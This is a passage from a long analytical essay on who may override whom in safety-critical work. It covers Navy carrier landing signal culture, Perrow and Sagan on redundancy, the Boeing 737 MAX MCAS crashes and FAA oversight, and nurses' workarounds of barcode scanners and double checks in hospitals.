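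The Navy's air training command tested landing signal officers on what to do if someone shouts "waveoff" when an aircraft is about to land (CNATRA, 2003). The correct answer is to send the aircraft round immediately and discuss the call afterwards. It is wrong to check first who shouted and whether that person is credible, or to ignore the call and rely on one's own view of the aircraft. According to the answer key, nobody within the training command ever needs to second-guess a waveoff call, whoever makes it.

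On a carrier, an order to stop takes priority over an order to continue, and stopping is usually safe. This rule avoids the problem that the Tupolev crew faced over Überlingen, where neither of the two orders was safe in itself. The rule does not let a junior sailor bring in an aircraft that an officer has waved off. It works less well when stopping is dangerous, for instance if the aircraft is almost out of fuel.

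### How the Navy organises the departure from rank

A sailor who stopped flight operations for no good reason might have to explain the decision and face criticism, but Rochlin and colleagues found that he would not be penalised for being wrong. If he was right, his superiors often congratulated him in public. The Navy had therefore removed the kind of penalty that Woods thought would deter people from overruling a machine. Superiors still reviewed the decision later, when there was time to defer to rank again.

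The researchers thought stable ranks made this informality easier. Everyone knew who could settle a dispute and roughly how promotion worked, so people had little reason to hoard information or undermine one another. The navigation bridge operated under more formal rules, although Roberts thought a similar freedom to speak up would help there too.

The crew trained constantly because almost all of it changed every 40 months or so. Chief petty officers, the senior enlisted specialists, carried much of the knowledge from ship to ship. Everyone except the most junior people taught others while learning their own jobs, and a typical lieutenant commander was also preparing for his next job. The researchers believed that this turnover, which might be expected to cause errors, also protected the ship from complacency, because newcomers questioned established methods and the chiefs had to defend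 them.

Before a deployment, the crew practised landing single aircraft for weeks and then gradually increased the traffic. On one ship the Navy cut two weeks from this period to save money. The crew had to finish training in the middle of a demanding exercise, and the researchers saw that this increased the risks. Stopping a deployment was much harder than stopping a landing, which a junior sailor could do. The researchers warned that the Navy's "can-do" culture made officers reluctant to admit that a ship was not ready.

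The researchers described the manuals as a record of past errors, useful for ruling out actions with known bad results but not for explaining how to run the whole ship well. A later flight deck manual from the Naval Air Systems Command (2010) makes compliance mandatory unless someone has authorised an exception, but says that standardisation is not meant to stifle individual initiative.

*Collective Mind in Organizations* (Weick and Roberts, 1993) gives a psychological account of how the crew worked together, in which each person understands that the system consists of many people's connected actions and fits their own actions to the others'. This helps explain why unwritten practice did not obviously lead to practical drift. People on a flight deck depend on one another at every landing, so they are likely to discover quickly if their expectations differ.

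### How reliable were the carriers?

In April 1987, while the team was on board, the Enterprise recorded its 250,000th arrested landing. Each landing required setting four arresting-gear engines, so there had been about a million settings, and the records contained no setting error that had caused the loss of an aircraft. On the much newer Carl Vinson, nobody could recall a reportable incident of any kind in the first 70,000 landings.

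Experienced officers and chiefs estimated that the whole fleet had had six or seven serious setting errors in 20 years. From this, the researchers put the rate of uncorrected errors with serious consequences at about one in a million settings, and compared it to the risk of a mid-air collision on a domestic airline flight. The comparison slightly understates the carriers' risk, because a landing involves four settings, so the risk per landing would be about one in 250,000.

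At that rate, which is estimated from people's memories, a ship with the Enterprise's history would have had one serious error on average, and about 37% of such ships would have had none. The Enterprise's clean record therefore fits the estimate but does not show that she was safer than the rest of the fleet.

The Navy also kept no record of wrong settings that someone corrected in time, so nobody could calculate how many errors the listeners caught, or whether a dozen listeners caught more than three would have. If the teams rarely made mistakes in the first place, the excellent record could have come mostly from careful setting rather than from the cross-checks.

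According to US Navy figures quoted by Flight Safety Australia, 776 naval aircraft were destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. But the Navy also changed its ships, aircraft, landing equipment and training over those years, so the totals do not show how much of the improvement came from letting junior people stop a landing.

### Perrow and Sagan: why more checks may not help

The sociologist Charles Perrow had reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which the carrier researchers took as their starting point. He argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems with both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that small failures combine in ways nobody expected, and tight coupling means that one event leads to the next so quickly that people have little time or slack to recover. Perrow called these accidents normal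 because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare.

Perrow also argued that complex systems need decentralised control, because people close to an unexpected failure need freedom to work out what is happening. Tightly coupled systems, in his view, need central control, because there is no time for local experiments and everyone must respond in a prescribed way. He thought an organisation could not satisfy both demands at once.

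The carriers seem to be a counterexample to Perrow's argument, since the same people at different times followed strict routines, negotiated as equals and deferred to rank. However, a wave-off also makes the work less tightly coupled, because it interrupts a dangerous sequence and lets the crew start again. A defender of Perrow could therefore accept everything the researchers saw but deny that we can learn much from it about, say, a nuclear reactor, where stopping the reaction does not immediately remove the heat.

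Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, examined the value of backups. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts told Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) gives three reasons why more guards could make the facilities less secure.

- Common-mode error: the extra guards may share a weakness or introduce a new one. If one guard in 1,000 would help an attacker, the chance of having at least one such guard is about 1% in a force of ten and 9.5% in a force of 100.
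- Social shirking: each guard may do less because others are also watching.
- Overcompensation: people who feel better protected may take greater risks.

All three could occur on a carrier. Separate teams in separate compartments set the four arresting-gear engines, so one team's mistake would not affect the other three. But if someone identified the aircraft wrongly, all four teams could set the same wrong weight. Rochlin and colleagues recognised that a collective failure could begin with such an error, and pointed to further independent checks in the tower. They gave less attention to the possibility that each of a dozen listeners might rely on the others to listen.

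Overcompensation is harder to dismiss, because the Navy did use its skill to work closer to the limit. The researchers noted that the deck would have been considerably less dangerous with fewer aircraft and spares. The Navy carried as many as it could because it also wanted fighting power. Sagan might call this overcompensation, but the Navy would probably reply that fighting power is the reason to have a carrier.

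### What evidence could settle the dispute

Sagan's argument depends on how large each effect is. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error. The simulation shows that the mechanisms can work as Sagan described under the model's assumptions, but real guards might behave differently.

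Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that larger forces can backfire and added other reasons, such as guards no longer feeling like valued members of a team. Interviews at some American nuclear plants suggested that this was already happening. But Bunn pointed out, as Sagan had acknowledged, that the argument shows only that the number of guards needs careful thought. More guards could still bring a substantial benefit. This reply is sound and also applies to the carriers, where each additional listener could be worth having even if some listened less carefully than they would alone.

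The larger dispute is hard to test because both sides expect accidents to be rare. Perrow's theory does not predict how soon one will happen, and the carrier researchers never claimed that the ships they studied could not have one, so a single disaster or another decade without one would fit either view.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticised both schools, partly for confusing reliability with safety. During a landing, an arresting-gear engine that works perfectly on the wrong setting is reliable but can still destroy an aircraft. A wave-off is a failure to land as planned, but it may save the crew. Counting only completed operations would therefore penalise the Navy for the wave-off while crediting it for the engine's operation.

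The research had no comparison group of failing organisations doing similar work, and the researchers admitted that their comparisons with other organisations were far from complete. If failing organisations also trained and talked constantly and let junior people stop the work, these habits could not explain the carriers' success. The units the researchers observed may not have been typical of the Navy. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on this research, points out that flight operations are only part of the work of a ship that also has to navigate, handle weapons, and house and feed 6,000 people.

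The researchers did suggest one comparison, with the Soviet Navy, which was about to build a large nuclear-powered carrier. It had no tradition of operating such ships, a more rigid structure, and less training on the job. The researchers predicted that its crews would need several training cycles of two or three years each to approach Western levels of activity, and would probably lose lives while learning. But the Soviet Union never finished the ship. Even if it had, the effects of inexperience and rigidity would have been hard to separate.

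A better study could compare similar ships before and after a change in who may stop operations, and record corrected errors and unnecessary stops as well as accidents. Hospital researchers have studied part of the question more directly by measuring the effects of a second person's check.

### Rule-based safety and managed safety

The carriers combined two kinds of protection that French specialists call *sécurité réglée*, or rule-based safety, and *sécurité gérée*, or managed safety. Rule-based safety avoids accidents through careful design and compliance with procedures. Managed safety relies on experienced people who can deal with situations that the designers did not foresee. *Compliance and Initiative in the Production of Safety* (Le Coze and Journé, 2024) brings together work on the tension between the two.

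Industries differ in how much they need rules and judgment. Rochlin and colleagues contrasted the carriers with civil air traffic control, where fixed separation distances are designed to keep aircraft well within safe limits. Carrier crews worked much closer to those limits and had to use more judgment. They still relied on rules for repetitive tasks, such as setting the arresting gear, which they did between 600 and 1,000 times on a busy day.

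In his introduction to the book, Le Coze argues that expertise cannot replace rules. Many rules exist because people died without them. The Titanic, for example, had only about half the lifeboats it needed, and ships afterwards had to carry enough for everyone. But rules can also create danger. In 1842, after a train crash at Meudon in France, many of the 55 people who died could not escape the fire because a railway employee had locked the carriage doors after departure. The railway then changed its rule on locking doors. Le Coze argues more broadly that rules protect people only if workers have the expertise to interpret them and the conditions to carry them out.

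*In Search of Autonomy* (2021) takes this further by treating autonomy as something people develop through their dealings with rules and with one another, including by learning when to follow a rule closely and when to adapt it. It rejects the usual view that more rules mean less autonomy. The Norwegian study drew on 52 interviews and more than ten hours of observation in a factory and a hospital unit, both high-risk workplaces. It distinguishes four patterns in the relationship between rules and autonomy, which it calls passive, loyal, self-promoting and co-generative learning.

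The flight deck supports part of this argument. A rule gives a sailor the freedom to stop a landing, and the sailor needs training and experience to recognise when to use it. But the sailor also needs freedom from interference, because a deeper understanding of the rule would not help much if a petty officer could punish a mistaken stop. The Norwegian interviews also cannot show which of the four patterns leads to fewer accidents.

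People may also follow a rule for years after it has lost its purpose. *Organizing for Reliability* repeats an old military story about an officer who asked why a gun crew performed one step in its drill. Nobody knew until a First World War veteran recognised that one of the soldiers was holding horses that were no longer there. The book suggests that high-reliability organisations probably have such leftover rules too.

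## The Boeing 737 MAX: pilots answerable for a function they had not been told about

An airline pilot has much wider formal authority than a sailor who is allowed to stop a landing. Under US rules, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the flight and has the final say over how to conduct it. In Indonesia, the pilot in command must also judge whether the aircraft is fit to fly and discontinue the flight if it becomes unairworthy. These duties are based on the assumption that pilots know what their aircraft can do without their input.

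In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, describes the first flight and the design decisions behind the crash.

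### How MCAS worked

The MAX was a new version of an airliner first certified in 1967, and it had larger engines than its predecessor. Boeing found that the engines and their housings would change how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wings stall and lose lift. Regulations did not allow the control column to become easier to pull as the aircraft approached a stall. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would not need simulator training. MCAS was meant to satisfy the regulations and keep the handling similar.

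It moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that pitches the nose up or down, and operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It worked as follows:

1. A sensor on each side of the nose measured the angle of attack. Two flight control computers took turns to run MCAS, one per flight, and each read only the sensor on its own side.
2. If the reading was too high, the computer turned the stabiliser nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, which took about nine seconds.
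3. If the pilot pressed the electric trim switches to bring the nose back up, MCAS stopped.
4. Five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS could start again if the reading was still too high.

Pulling back on the control column normally stopped any automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser. Boeing disabled this safeguard while MCAS was operating, because a pilot flying by hand towards a stall would often be pulling back.

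A pilot's normal correction therefore reset MCAS and allowed it to act again. If the correction was too small, each activation left the aircraft further out of balance, and two full activations could bring the stabiliser to its nose-down limit. KNKT describes three ways to keep control. The crew could stop using the electric trim, so that MCAS did not reset, or use it long enough to undo each activation completely. They could also flip two cutout switches to disconnect the trim motor and adjust the stabiliser with a hand-turned wheel.

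### More power and no entry in the manual

Boeing originally limited MCAS to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement, out of a possible 4.2 degrees nose-down. Flight tests showed that MCAS needed more movement at low speed, and in March 2016 Boeing raised the low-speed limit to 2.5 degrees.

In discussions with the FAA that began the same month, Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the crew manual and the list of differences from the previous model. It argued that MCAS worked in the background, that pilots would not expect to encounter it in normal operation, and that existing procedures covered any failure. Under the regulations, manufacturers were also not supposed to fill manuals with information that was unrelated to airworthiness or outside the crew's control. The FAA agreed to Boeing's proposal. According to KNKT, Boeing and the FAA did not discuss the kind of failure that later occurred.

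Many crews also lacked a warning that the two sensors disagreed. Boeing had certified this warning as standard equipment, but the software displayed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which Lion Air had not chosen. After the MAX entered service, Boeing reviewed the mistake, decided that it did not affect safety, and scheduled a correction for the next software update.

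### The pilot in the safety assessment

In assessing an MCAS failure, Boeing assumed that pilots would notice the unwanted movement and respond within three seconds by pulling back on the column. They would then use the trim switches to remove the load. If the movement continued, they would recognise a "runaway stabiliser" and follow a memorised procedure that includes using the cutout switches.

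On these assumptions, Boeing rated the failure "major", one step below "hazardous". A hazardous rating would have required a formal analysis of how single faults could cause the failure, and in KNKT's view the design would then generally have needed two sensors. The House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) claims that relying on one sensor broke an FAA requirement. KNKT says the "major" rating did not require a second sensor, so on its account the mistake was in the rating itself.

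The simulator tests behind the rating were too easy. Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would but did not simulate the false sensor reading that might set it off. The test pilots therefore did not have to deal with conflicting airspeeds or the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. Engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and decided they were no worse than a single one, because pilots would correct each in turn. KNKT is inconsistent about whether Boeing tested the increased limit of 2.5 degrees in the simulator. It reports in one place that Boeing tested it and rated the effect minor, and in another that the tests never went that far.

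### The crew that recovered

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air MAX. The new one read about 21 degrees too high. The required installation test should have revealed this. The engineer said the sensor had passed, but the photographs he gave investigators as evidence came from a different aircraft.

That evening the aircraft left for Jakarta. The stick shaker started just after take-off and continued for the rest of the flight, about 96 minutes. The captain compared the instruments, found that his were wrong and gave control to the first officer. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The first officer said the column was too heavy to hold, and the captain cut the power to the electric trim with the cutout switches. When he turned the power back on a few minutes later, the nose-down movement returned almost at once, so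 he cut the power again and the crew flew on with manual trim.

They reached this solution after 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 activations. They had several advantages over the crew that flew the aircraft next. The captain had discussed the sensor replacement with the engineer before departure. He handed control to the pilot with reliable instruments, which freed him to watch what the aircraft was doing. An off-duty pilot was also in the cockpit. Unnamed sources in The Jakarta Post's *Pilot who hitched a ride saved doomed Lion Air's 737* (2019) said he told the crew to cut power to the motor. KNKT says only that he warned them the aircraft was diving, and credits the captain with the decision.

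The next crew learned little from this recovery. In the maintenance log, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude warnings and a warning light, but not the stick shaker, the runaway stabiliser or his use of the cutout switches. Engineers in Jakarta worked on the faults he had listed and released the aircraft for flight. He also wrote in an electronic safety report that the trim had run in the wrong direction. Lion Air's safety department acknowledged the report at about 08:30 the next morning, two hours after the aircraft had crashed.

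### The two accidents

Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October with 189 people on board. The stick shaker started again, and the captain, who was flying, asked for the unreliable airspeed checklist. This was a reasonable choice given the warnings he could see, but one step on the checklist required a stable aircraft, and MCAS made that impossible.

After the crew retracted the flaps for the second time, MCAS activated 21 times in just over five minutes. The crew countered each activation, mostly with the captain operating the trim switches. He then asked the first officer to take over without mentioning how much trim he had been using. The first officer made only short corrections while the captain talked to air traffic control. The force on the column rose to 103 pounds, well above the 75 pounds that regulations allow for short periods. The recordings end about a minute after the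 handover.

After the crash, Boeing told airlines about MCAS and issued a bulletin instructing pilots to treat this kind of movement as a runaway stabiliser. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. Its left sensor read 74.5 degrees, against 15.3 on the right. According to the preliminary findings, the crew countered MCAS with the electric trim and then used the cutout switches, but could not move the stabiliser by hand. MCAS issued four nose-down commands, one of which had no effect because the power was off. The last one moved the stabiliser, so the crew had probably turned the power back on to use the electric trim. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off.

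| Flight | Electric trim against MCAS | Cutout switches | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | Not enough to remove the load consistently | Used after 3 min 40 s | Landed safely |
| Lion Air, 29 October 2018 | Captain kept control; first officer used too little | Never used | All 189 died |
| Ethiopian Airlines, 10 March 2019 | Used, but did not restore balance | Used, but manual trim failed | All 157 died |

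### Lost authority or poor flying?

MCAS only partly fits the explanation that automation has taken authority away from pilots while leaving them responsible. The pilots could override every activation, and the cutout switches were within reach. The Lion Air crews kept their formal authority but lacked the information to see what they were overriding, which left them in a double bind. The Ethiopian crew knew more, but the switches that disconnected MCAS also disconnected the electric trim they needed to recover.

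The other explanation is that better crews would have survived. Roger Cox, a retired American accident investigator and former airline pilot, asked in Fortune (2018) why one Lion Air crew had coped and the next had not. KNKT criticised several aspects of the second crew's performance. The first officer did not carry out the initial checklist steps from memory and had trouble finding the checklist, although it was listed on the handbook's cover. Instructors had previously noted his difficulties handling the aircraft. Neither pilot declared an emergency, so the controller kept giving them headings to fly, eight in all, which added to their workload. The NTSB likewise argued that Ethiopia's final report covered the crew's performance too little, including their failure to reduce thrust; high speed makes the manual trim wheel very hard to turn.

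Crew performance helps explain why the same aircraft landed safely one night and crashed the next morning, but it is a poor defence of the design. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports the NTSB's conclusion that the pilots' responses on all three flights differed from Boeing's assumptions. Even the successful crew needed minutes to recognise the runaway. A safety assessment has to work for the ordinary range of airline pilots, including a first officer with weak handling skills, and Boeing's did not predict what any of the three crews would do. Better training could have brought pilots' responses closer to Boeing's assumptions, but Boeing had designed the MAX to require as little new training as possible.

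KNKT identified nine contributing factors and, according to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), regarded Boeing as the catalyst but not the sole cause. Blame can easily fall on the last people able to intervene, because their mistakes come closest to the crash.

### Who can override whom at Boeing and Airbus

Boeing's design principles make the pilot "the final authority for the operation of the airplane". Kahn and her co-authors contrast this with Airbus, which sets hard limits. An Airbus pilot can manoeuvre freely within the range in which the aircraft flies safely, but the computer blocks commands that would take the aircraft outside that range and cause structural damage or loss of control. Boeing uses soft limits, which warn pilots and resist their commands but let pilots override them.

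Hard limits protect passengers from a pilot's mistake, while soft limits let the pilot act when the computer is wrong or an emergency requires something the designers did not expect. But hard limits depend on correct sensor data. They may also leave pilots with little experience of flying without that protection. Kahn and colleagues raise this concern about Air France flight 447, an Airbus that crashed in the Atlantic in 2009. Ice disrupted its speed measurements, the autopilot switched off, and the crew stalled the aircraft and failed to recover.

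Kahn and colleagues suggest that MCAS may have violated Boeing's principle of designing for pilots' past training and experience. It also violated the Airbus principle that automation must not work against the pilot within the normal range of flight unless safety absolutely requires it. The pilots could technically override MCAS, as Boeing's philosophy demanded, but they had to do so repeatedly, against a function they could not identify.

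Both manufacturers have good safety records, and Kahn and colleagues do not consider either approach inherently better. They emphasise that designers must apply their philosophy consistently and explain departures from it. This is sound advice, but an explanation alone would not have corrected the MAX's single-sensor design.

### Boeing employees who checked for the FAA

Pilots could not have examined the design themselves, so they depended on the regulator to do it. US law allows the FAA to delegate certification work, and Boeing has held a general authorisation, called an Organization Designation Authorization, since 2009. Boeing selects employees to represent the FAA and judge whether designs comply with safety regulations, and an FAA office oversees them. A 2011 audit found that such delegates had made about 90% of the compliance decisions for a new design at one aircraft manufacturer.

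The arrangement gives the FAA access to expertise and staff that it lacks, but it creates an authority-responsibility mismatch because employees paid by Boeing make findings for which the FAA remains responsible. The FAA's rules therefore required its own engineers to take part directly in safety-critical decisions. The engineers relied on Boeing's descriptions and plans to identify these decisions.

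This dependence mattered when Boeing increased the power of MCAS. Boeing told the FAA's flight test staff and changed one system description, but did not update the stabiliser's safety assessment. KNKT concluded that the FAA's flight control specialists may therefore not have known about the change. It blamed Boeing for the missing document and the FAA for inadequate oversight.

Foreign regulators added little independent scrutiny. Indonesian officials spent ten days at Boeing in April 2017, where the company's presentations included MCAS. They relied largely on the FAA's certification papers and approved the aircraft the following month. Lion Air's pilots had still not heard of MCAS at the time of the crash, more than a year after Boeing presented it to Indonesia's regulator.

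The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) goes further than KNKT and accuses the FAA of "regulatory capture", meaning it served the company it was supposed to regulate. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and the phrase is a political judgement as well as a finding. But there is other evidence that the delegates' independence was weak. In Boeing's 2016 survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

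In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had given deceptive information about MCAS to the FAA group responsible for pilot training requirements. A jury acquitted one of the pilots in 2022, and in November 2025 a judge dismissed the criminal case against Boeing at the government's request.

Boeing and the FAA maintained that the MAX had complied with the regulations. The House Transportation Committee took this as proof that the regulations were defective. That follows if the aircraft did comply, but the committee's own claim about the single sensor suggests it did not. Either way, the design passed the checks even though it depended on an unrealistic idea of how pilots would respond.

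### What changed afterwards

The FAA lifted its grounding order in November 2020, after 20 months. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors instead of relying on one, and shuts down if they differ too much. It activates only once for each high reading instead of repeatedly, and a pilot can always counter it with the control column alone. Boeing corrected the missing sensor warning, and the FAA required simulator training before pilots returned to the MAX. The warning and the training gave pilots the information they had lacked.

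The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including information about systems that can act without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf, and company managers face penalties for interfering with those employees' work. The FAA must also itself review the assumptions about human behaviour behind critical design features before it delegates decisions on them. This last requirement addresses the error in the MCAS assessment most directly, but its value depends on whether the FAA tests the assumptions under realistic conditions.

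The same law required modern crew-alerting systems on airliners certified after 2022, which would have affected two more versions of the MAX. Congress exempted them but required Boeing to add another check on the angle of attack and a way to silence a false stick-shaker warning.

In 2019 the FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX because workers had not refitted four bolts, and the FAA tightened its oversight of production. In September 2025 it began allowing Boeing to issue some of the certificates again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. Each certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly, so this decision did not restore Boeing's power to judge the design.

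## Hospital medication rounds: workarounds and double checks

Boeing's safety assessment relied on the pilot to catch a fault that the design had let through, and hospitals rely on nurses in much the same way. Colleagues may notice a wrong prescription before it reaches the ward, but a mistake at the bedside usually reaches the patient. According to *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings*, a plan for a British study, English hospitals make an estimated 37 million administration errors a year, of which 2.8 million are moderate or severe in terms of harm.

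Many hospitals have added two checks at this point, a barcode scanner and a second nurse. Nurses often carry out both checks differently from how hospital policy describes.

### The chain from prescription to patient

Several people handle a medicine before the patient takes it, and each has a different chance to catch an error.

| Link | Assigned task | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriber | Choose the drug, dose, route and times | A dose based on the wrong guideline |
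| Pharmacist | Verify the order and the patient's medication history | A first dose given before the pharmacist arrives |
| Nurse | Compare the medicine with the order, identify the patient, give the dose and record it | A slip during an interruption |
| Barcode scanner | Compare the medicine and the patient's wristband with the electronic record | A wrong order, or anything the nurse does not scan |
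| Second nurse, for some medicines | Repeat the first nurse's check | An error that both nurses overlook |

The scanner helps the nurse confirm five "rights": the right patient, drug, dose, route and time. If a code does not match the record, the system alerts the nurse, who can correct the mistake or override the alert and enter a reason. The system checks the codes against the doctor's order, so it cannot detect that the doctor ordered the wrong drug. Lichtner and Dowding explain in *Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration* that the system can prevent an error only if the nurse completes the scans before giving the medicine, and does so for one patient at a time.

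The earlier links can be weaker than the table suggests. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues, 2024) draws on 230 hours of observation on three English children's wards. Junior doctors did most of the prescribing and sometimes could not find the relevant guideline. A pharmacist usually spent two or three hours a day on each ward and got involved only after a patient's first dose, so pharmacists seldom stopped an error before it reached a child.

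Parents filled some of the gaps, although they had no formal role in the system. When one hospital admitted a child who took warfarin, a blood thinner, nobody on the staff knew how to manage it. The parent supplied the treatment records and did all the monitoring and testing.

### How nurses worked around the scanners

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched and shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, sat in on hospital meetings and analysed a month of override records. At one hospital, a team also listed 202 ways the medication process could fail, 92 of which involved the barcode system. The researchers combined these methods because nurses might not mention a workaround in an interview, and an observer might not understand the reason for it.

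One study identified 15 types of workaround. In seven, nurses or doctors left out a step, for example by scanning a medicine without reading its label. In one, nurses recorded a dose before the patient had swallowed it. The other seven added or changed steps. For example, nurses carried several patients' medicines at once, muted alarms that might wake people, or scanned one packet several times instead of scanning each packet in the dose.

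The researchers also found 31 probable causes, most of which lay outside the nurse's control.

| Origin | Number of causes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 12 | The pharmacy sends two 20 mg tablets, but the scanner accepts only the code for one 40 mg tablet |
| Technology | 11 | The beep for a wrong scan resembles the beep for a correct one |
| Task | 3 | Scanning takes longer than another method |
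| Surroundings | 3 | Noise on the ward drowns out the alarm |
| Patient | 2 | A sterile drape covers the wristband |

Some attempted fixes made the problems worse. Labels reminding staff to scan the barcode sometimes covered it. After some batteries failed, staff kept the devices charging continually, which made the batteries fail sooner. Almost every workaround had several possible causes, so a hospital that fixed one could expect the workaround to continue. For example, nurses had 19 possible reasons for giving a medicine without scanning it.

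The study did not measure how many patients the workarounds harmed or which workarounds led to the most errors. The nurses also knew someone was watching them, so they probably followed the rules more closely than usual.

### What the override records miss

In December 2005, nurses at four of the hospitals overrode the system for 10.3% of the 307,698 doses they recorded and overrode the patient check on 4.2% of 142,203 occasions. In more than three-quarters of the medication overrides, nurses said the barcode would not scan, without indicating whether the code or the scanner was at fault. A missing or unreadable wristband accounted for about 60% of the patient overrides. These figures suggest that equipment and labels caused most of the overrides, but they rely on the reasons nurses entered, and "would not scan" is an easy reason to give in a hurry.

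Managers can see an override, but when a nurse scans a spare copy of a patient's barcode, the record looks like a correct identification. Override records can therefore make a ward seem more compliant than it is.

Dutch researchers used disguised observation to count workarounds directly. According to *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals*, they saw at least one in 62.7% of 5,793 administrations between 2014 and 2016. The odds of a workaround were 3.6 times as high on the round between 6 and 10 pm as in the morning. This figure of 62.7% is not directly comparable with the American one because the hospitals and definitions differed, but it suggests how often workarounds can happen without an override.

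In *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*, van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018) found workarounds in 66% of administrations and linked them to medication errors. A rushed round or a badly labelled drug could lead to both, so the link does not prove that the workarounds caused the errors.

Scanners still catch mistakes. At the four American hospitals, 23,828 alerts in one year apparently led nurses to change what they were doing, nearly four for every 1,000 medicines or patients checked. In a rigorous early test elsewhere, errors other than wrong timing fell by 41%. Four reviews summarised in the British study plan suggest that scanning may reduce errors of dose, drug, patient and route but has little effect on timing errors. Results vary considerably between hospitals, perhaps because staff use the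 systems so differently.

### When a workaround removes a safeguard

Some workarounds are a reasonable response to a process that doesn't work. On the English wards, liquid medicines dripped onto their labels and made the barcodes illegible. A nurse with such a bottle and a child due for a dose could not complete the scan, so forbidding her to override the scanner would only have delayed the medicine. She could instead read the label, compare it with the prescription, override the scanner and record why. The patient still had the nurse's check, though not the computer's, and the hospital had a record of the problem.

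Koppel and colleagues found copies of patients' barcodes on door frames, carts and clipboards, and on nurses' belts and sleeves. Nurses scan the wristband to confirm which patient is in the bed. Scanning a copy confirms only that the nurse has chosen the right copy, so the system can approve a medicine for one patient while the nurse gives it to another. Nurses can also override an automated dispensing cabinet to get a drug before a pharmacist has verified the order, which may save a life in an emergency. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, cites a warning that frequent non-urgent overrides endanger patients because they bypass the pharmacist.

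The two kinds of workaround differ in whether anyone still makes the comparison that the skipped step was meant to provide. The nurse's motive does not distinguish them, because practical obstacles also encouraged nurses to keep copies of barcodes nearby. Some computer carts, for example, were too big for the patients' rooms or had to stay plugged in in the corridor. A manager who counts only rule-breaking would treat the ruined label and the copied wristband alike. Both require repairs to the process, but scanning copied wristbands also needs to stop at once.

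One way to stop workarounds is to make the scan compulsory. *A Quantifiable 3D Closed-Loop Framework for Controlled Substance Safety* describes a hospital system for controlled drugs that either prevented staff from completing a step without scanning or logged an exception. In the 90 days after its introduction, staff carried out the required checks in 3,303 of 3,311 cases. These figures come from the system's own records, which might not distinguish a scan of a wristband from a scan of a copy. Controlled drugs are also a small part of a nurse's work. On a busy general ward with damaged labels, the same barrier could delay many correct doses.

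### Why two checks should be independent

A second nurse seems a simpler safeguard because she can read a smudged label and recognise a patient. How much she reduces errors depends on whether she makes the same mistakes as her colleague. The figures below are illustrative, not hospital measurements.

If each nurse misses 10% of errors, the first misses 100 out of 1,000. A second nurse who checks independently misses 10 of those 100, so together they miss 1%.

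Now suppose the second nurse accepts her colleague's answer without checking in 20% of cases. She accepts 20 of the 100 missed errors this way, then checks the other 80 and misses eight. Together the nurses now miss 28 errors out of 1,000, or 2.8%, nearly three times as many as before.

| How often the second nurse simply follows the first | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|
| Never | 1% |
| In 20% of cases | 2.8% |
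| In 50% of cases | 5.5% |
| Always | 10% |

If the second nurse always accepts the first nurse's result, her signature adds no protection. The calculation also leaves out errors that are hard for anyone to spot. Two nurses may both misread an ambiguous label, even if neither influences the other.

Hospitals call a double check "primed" when the first nurse tells the second something the second should have found for herself, such as the drug's name or dose. Priming tells the second nurse what she is expected to see, though it may not always make her agree.

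### What happened at a Sydney children's hospital

In 2016, researchers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. The hospital's step-by-step policy required two nurses to check most medicines and barred the first nurse from sharing details that might influence the second. The researchers recorded how the nurses carried out each check. A reviewer who did not know which doses the nurses had double-checked then compared the observations with the medical records to find errors.

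Where the policy required a double check, nurses carried out a complete one for about 93% of doses. Only 36 of the 3,563 checks, or 1%, were independent.

| | Double check required | Double check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Doses with an independent check | 36 | 7 |
| Doses with a primed check | 3,296 | 409 |
| Errors per 100 doses with a double check | 72 | 29 |
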